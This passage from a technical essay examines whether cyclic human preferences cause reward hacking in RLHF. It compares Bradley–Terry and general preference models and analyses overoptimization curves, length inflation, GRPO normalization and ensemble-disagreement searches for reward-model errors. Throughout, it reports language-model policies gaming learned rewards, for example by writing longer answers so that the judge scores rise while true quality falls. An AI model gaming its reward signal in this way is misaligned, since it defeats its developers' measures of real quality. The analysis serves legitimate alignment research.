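Repeated labels from different people measure the population's preferences. Testing whether one person's preferences cycle requires repeated labels from that person on all three pairs. If an AI judge gives the same output every time, its repeated verdicts add no information and should not count as independent labels.

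Finally, each pair has to appear equally often in both orders, because more labels reduce noise but not position bias. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good, and being shown first adds 0.5 to a response's log odds of being preferred. If developers always show A before B, B before C and C before A, each response will beat the one shown after it 62% of the time, and the false cycle will look more certain as labels accumulate. Balancing the orders returns all three rates to 50%.

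## Whether cycles cause reward hacking in language models

Policies hack learned rewards even when the preferences contain no cycles. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They fitted smaller reward models to the gold model's labels on pairs of responses, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold model gave every response a single number, so the true preferences were transitive.

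As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, note that the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the KL penalty and the amount of preference data.

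Later experiments with a scalar true reward found the same problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization weakened over successive rounds of retraining, though the gains from each round also shrank. In 2026 experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, policies exploited reward models that were too small to represent a known utility. Limited data and limited capacity are enough to produce errors like the inflated reward of the unrated response D.

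Cycles could still make reward hacking worse. To find out, researchers would have to vary how cyclic the preferences are while keeping the models, the amount of data and the training method the same.

### Online training with a general preference model

Umer and colleagues blame reward hacking on the scalar reward. They argue that quality has several dimensions and that a policy trained on one number will exploit whichever dimension affects that number most. They compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with the vector-only general preference model, both with 8 billion parameters, and trained them on the same Skywork-Reward preference data. Both policies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

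The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. Training with the Bradley–Terry model used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The general preference model gives each response six coordinates, which form three planes. In each plane, the new method compares a response with the other seven and averages the results. It standardizes these averages within each plane, then adds up each response's three standardized averages.

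A controller also tracks each plane's share of the variation between responses. It measures drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial ones. When drift exceeds 0.2, the controller gives less weight to the planes whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy.

The main measure was the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, controlled for length because the judge tends to favor longer answers. After three epochs, the policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward scored 41.92%, and the policy trained with the general preference model and the controller scored 56.51%.

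According to Umer and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry run had peaked earlier and then declined, but they give no scores by epoch for it. An appendix lists 43.18% for the same method and model size. If that was the peak, the decline was only about 1.3 points. They do give scores by epoch for the general preference model:

| Epoch | With controller | Without controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.83% | 49.74% |
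| 2 | 53.96% | 55.92% |
| 3 | 56.51% | 52.84% |
| 4 | 56.84% | 51.46% |
| 5 | 56.47% | 47.82% |

Without the controller, the policy lost about eight points after the second epoch and finished 8.65 points behind. Its preference model could represent cycles, but that alone did not prevent the decline. With a 2-billion-parameter preference model, the uncontrolled policy fell by 9.35 points over the same period. One would expect ordinary overoptimization to cause a larger fall with a smaller preference model.

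These results don't fully establish reward hacking, which also requires the learned score to keep rising. Umer and colleagues illustrate the learned scores with a sketch and give no measured values.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the controller explains. At the end of the third epoch, the uncontrolled run's drift was 0.11, well below the 0.2 at which the controller acts, yet the two runs already differed by 3.67 points. Drift may have briefly exceeded 0.2 earlier. The difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs, which the paper does not measure.

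### What could explain the gain

Both preference models learned from the same data, so the experiment did not vary how cyclic the preferences were. It did change several other things at once, and the paper tests some of them separately:

| Version of the method, after three epochs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, three planes | 56.51% | 1,600 |
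| No controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| One normalization shared by all planes | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| Two planes | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| One plane | 44.21% | 1,738 |

The one-plane result is the most informative about cycles. A single plane can represent a symmetric three-way cycle, although Umer and colleagues treat this version as equivalent to a scalar reward because training gives each response one average score within its group. This version scored 2.3 points above the Bradley–Terry run, or one point if the baseline is the 43.18% in the appendix. Most of the gain came with the second and third planes.

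Extra planes allow more complicated cycles, including a cycle plus a response that beats every member of it. They also let the model score several qualities separately, which helps even if preferences on each quality are transitive. A single plane accounts for all the variation, so drift is always zero and the controller never acts. Going from one plane to three therefore adds dimensions, separate normalization and a working controller at the same time.

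Umer and colleagues also give a formal argument for using several dimensions. Suppose one policy does better than another in one dimension and worse in all the others. If its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain, it gets the lower total, whereas the scalar reward they use for comparison ranks it higher. But a scalar reward equal to the weighted total would also rank it lower, so the argument shows the value of weighing every dimension and does not depend on cycles.

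Normalization can exaggerate a weak cycle. Suppose a group of eight responses contains three copies of A, three of B and two of C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a score of s. The average scores are then s/7 for A, −s/7 for B and 0 for C. Dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.15, −1.15 and 0, whatever the value of s. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a cycle in which each winner is preferred 51% of the time therefore affects the policy update as strongly as one in which each winner is preferred 90% of the time. Ordinary GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward similarly magnifies small gaps caused by label noise.

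A better comparison would use several scalar rewards, one for each quality, with the same normalization and controller. If they worked just as well, the ability to represent cycles would not explain the result.

### General preference models and longer answers

Umer and colleagues' own baselines include a case where a general preference model seems easier to exploit. These baseline results come from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the vector-only model. They used that model and a Bradley–Terry model as judges in two iterative methods. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) trains the policy on each response's average win rate against the others. General preference optimization (GPO) uses average log odds instead.

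The table shows the results after three rounds, with the Bradley–Terry figure first and the general preference model's second.

| Method and judge size | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.0%, 36.1% | 42.1%, 45.6% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.2%, 37.7% | 44.2%, 48.3% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.6%, 39.5% | 40.9%, 41.6% | 1,948, 2,385 |
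| GPO, 8 billion | 40.4%, 39.0% | 38.6%, 41.5% | 1,969, 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, the general preference model led to longer answers, a higher plain win rate and a lower length-controlled win rate, as we would expect if the policy gained partly by writing more. The starting model's answers averaged 1,959 tokens. In the GPO run with the 8-billion-parameter general model, the average rose from 2,115 to 3,249 tokens between the second and third rounds, while both win rates fell.

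Umer and colleagues link the growth to GPT-4-Turbo's preference for long answers. But GPT-4-Turbo only evaluated the finished policies, so the growth must come from the learned preference model or from how the policy trained on it. The comparison also matches the policies by number of rounds rather than by distance from the starting model, and a judge that gives more extreme scores could move the policy further in each round.

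*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports much less growth in answer length in a similar SPPO experiment. The starting model's answers averaged 2,106 tokens. After three rounds with 2-billion-parameter judges, the average was 2,168 tokens for the general preference model and 2,049 for Bradley–Terry. With 8-billion-parameter judges, it was 2,210 and 2,165. Training with the general preference model also gave a slightly higher length-controlled win rate at both sizes. Long answers are therefore a risk with some general preference models and training settings, but the ability to represent cycles doesn't automatically cause them.

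### Changing the weight of the cyclic part

The same study compares these judges with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds a scalar reward to the vector term. The table shows the policies' results after three rounds, first for the 2-billion-parameter judge and then for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench grades multi-turn conversations out of ten.

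| Judge used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1%, 40.6% | 40.9%, 43.7% | 8.08, 7.99 |
| Vector term only | 40.3%, 41.1% | 42.1%, 41.2% | 7.70, 7.55 |
| Hybrid, constant weights | 43.0%, 40.6% | 43.6%, 44.6% | 8.11, 8.21 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8%, 41.9% | 46.8%, 44.7% | 8.24, 7.86 |

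Training with the vector-only judge improved scores on two benchmarks but lowered the MT-Bench score below the starting model's. That could be a sign of overoptimization, though MT-Bench has only 80 prompts. The hybrid judge with constant weights avoided the decline. On AlpacaEval, it beat Bradley–Terry by about three points with the smaller judge and by almost nothing with the larger one.

The researchers consider the vector-only policy's average answer length of 2,168 tokens a sign of reward hacking. This is weak evidence, because the hybrid judge with constant weights led to slightly longer answers, averaging 2,191 tokens.

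They also tried other values of λ in the schedule described earlier, which comes closer to varying cyclicity than the other language-model experiments do. The table's constant weights correspond to λ = 0 and its changing weights to λ = 1. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 37.3% at λ = −2, which favors the vector (cyclic) part, and 40.2% at λ = 2. Giving more weight to the cyclic part therefore appears to have made the policy worse.

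But the extreme settings show that the two parts don't cleanly separate ranking from cycles. At λ = −2, the scalar part had weights of −1, −0.41 and −0.15 in the three rounds, so training penalized the responses that the scalar part ranked highly. The policy still scored more than four points higher than the starting model. A purely cyclic signal would probably not produce such a gain, so the vector part must have captured much of the ordinary ranking. At λ = 2, the vector part had the negative weights instead, and the policy scored only half a point less than with constant weights.

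This experiment changed the judge but kept the preference data the same. It shows how sensitive training is to two learned components, but not what happens when people's preferences become more cyclic.

### When a general model is easier to exploit

Formenti and colleagues argue that general preference models can be more prone to reward hacking when the true preferences are scalar. A reward model scores a response using evidence from every comparison that involves it. An unrestricted preference model has to estimate each pair separately, so it makes larger errors from the same labels, and an optimizer can exploit those errors.

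Their example has K responses and n labels for every pair. The true preferences follow a linear version of a scalar reward model,

P(i,j) = 1/2 + r(i) − r(j),

with rewards that add up to zero and lie between −1/4 and 1/4. The general estimate of P(i,j) is the share of the n labels in which i beat j. The reward estimate first averages each response's results,

r̂(i) = (1/K) Σⱼ [observed P(i,j) − 1/2],

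and then predicts each pair from the difference between two rewards.

Suppose all the preferences are close to even, so every observed win rate has about the same variance. The gap r̂(i) − r̂(j) is a sum divided by K, in which the result for i and j counts twice and the results for 2(K − 2) other pairs count once each. Its variance is therefore (4 + 2(K − 2))/K² = 2/K times that of a single observed win rate.

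With ten responses and 100 labels per pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the general estimate and 2.2 for the reward estimate. If people prefer response i to response j 55% of the time, the general estimate gets the order wrong about 16% of the time and the reward estimate about 1% of the time.

Formenti and colleagues bound the largest error across all pairs, which matters more if optimization can target the largest errors. At 95% confidence, the bound in this example is 0.19 for the general estimate and 0.10 for the reward estimate. With 100 responses, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio of the general bound to the reward bound grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of responses. These are upper limits on the errors, so they do not show how much a trained policy would exploit either model.

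When preferences cycle, the general estimate becomes more accurate than the reward estimate once there are enough labels. In a symmetric cycle of three responses with margin a, the reward estimate predicts a tie for every pair, so it has an error of a that more data cannot remove. Let v be the variance of one observed win rate. The average squared error is v for the general estimate and 2v/3 + a² for the reward estimate. The general estimate is better when v is below 3a², which takes about 1/(12a²) labels per pair.

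Learning a cycle gives more accurate predictions than ignoring it only with enough labels. If each response in the cycle beats the next 70% of the time, two labels per pair are enough. If each beats the next 52% of the time, which is about the strength suggested by the misfit on Chatbot Arena, it takes about 210 labels per pair.

Trained preference models lie between these two estimates. A vector-only model with six coordinates per response can't fit every pair separately when there are many responses, so it also shares information between comparisons. Formenti and colleagues present their calculation as a heuristic argument and do not test it by optimizing policies against both kinds of model.

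### Finding the comparisons that a model reverses

Formenti and colleagues also use optimization to look for a preference model's errors before another policy exploits them. They trained five general preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much the models' predictions varied on each comparison. A language model served as the oracle for the true preferences.

On held-out comparisons, the five models' average prediction disagreed with the oracle 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most with each other, and 8% in the tenth where they disagreed least. Disagreement between the models is therefore a useful warning, but it does not reveal errors that all five share.

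The researchers then trained the follower described earlier to find such comparisons, and the leader to write responses that kept the models in agreement. They set the disagreement threshold so that it flagged 10% of the untrained policies' comparisons. Of 1,600 comparisons from the trained policies, 9.6% had disagreement above this threshold and were reversed, meaning the models' average favored the response the oracle rejected. For the untrained policies, the figure was 4.4%.

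The method is meant to find comparisons for people to relabel. Labels are usually the expensive part, and the method looks less useful when judged by errors found per label. Only 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged comparisons were reversed, compared with 34.3% of all the untrained policies' comparisons, so labeling a random selection from the untrained policies would have found slightly more errors per label. The search might still find different or more harmful errors. Formenti and colleagues have not tested whether relabeling the flagged comparisons makes the preference model harder to exploit.

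Models can disagree about a pair simply because their training data contains few similar examples. The experiment did not separate errors involving cycles from other errors or vary how often the oracle's preferences cycled.

### Stackelberg training and independent judges

Pásztor and colleagues also compared Stackelberg training with a standard reward-based method on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The reward-trained policy lost to the Stackelberg leader 61.3% of the time and to the policy trained toward the Nash equilibrium 60.7% of the time. However, the same learned preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results. A policy that exploited this model's errors would also score well, so the comparison cannot detect reward hacking.

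Their 8-billion-parameter experiment used separate tests. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 8.8%, far below the leader's and the follower's after training. On checkable instructions, the leader scored about four points above the starting model's 67.5%. The follower was less accurate than the leader, but training did not cause the difference, since the starting model scored only 59.9% when asked to revise an answer.

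These results show no sign that the policy raised its scores from the judge at the expense of instruction following. The plain win rates were about ten points below the length-controlled ones, which suggests that the answers were relatively short. Training on pairwise preferences does not always make answers longer.

Formenti and colleagues compared similar methods using an oracle other than the training judge. They trained two policies on the same preference model, one toward the Nash equilibrium and the other as a Stackelberg leader. The Stackelberg leader and a third policy, trained only to avoid disagreement among the five models, each beat the Nash policy in 54.9% of comparisons and roughly tied with each other.

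A policy never trained to be preferred did surprisingly well. This could be because the Nash policy exploited the preference model, because training was unstable, or because the run lasted only 63 updates. The comparison leaves out the starting model, so it does not show whether any of the three policies improved. Neither study varied how cyclic the preferences were.

### Varying the cycle

Researchers could run the missing experiment on whether cycles cause reward hacking by using an artificial judge whose preferences combine a scalar reward with a cyclic part. They would generate labels with the cyclic part at several strengths, keeping the prompts, responses, number of labels and training method the same. To isolate the effect of the cycle, they would also have to keep each response's total wins unchanged.

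Under equal sampling, the running example has the same fitted rewards as the cycle-free population described earlier, which prefers A to each of the other responses 60% of the time. In both populations, hard optimization therefore produces a policy that always gives A and wins 57% of comparisons with the uniform reference. But C beats A in the cyclic population, while no response beats A in the cycle-free one.

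If reward hacking is measured by the win rate against the reference, a single round of training with matched sampling should therefore show little extra hacking from the cycle. Researchers would have to test the policy against other responses to see any harm.

Uneven sampling should produce a larger effect. When the sampler mostly gave C, the running example led to a policy that always gives B and wins only 47% of comparisons with the uniform reference. The population without a cycle would still lead to a policy that always gives A and wins 57%. A similar gap in trained language models, growing with the strength of the cycle, would be direct evidence that cycles cause reward hacking.
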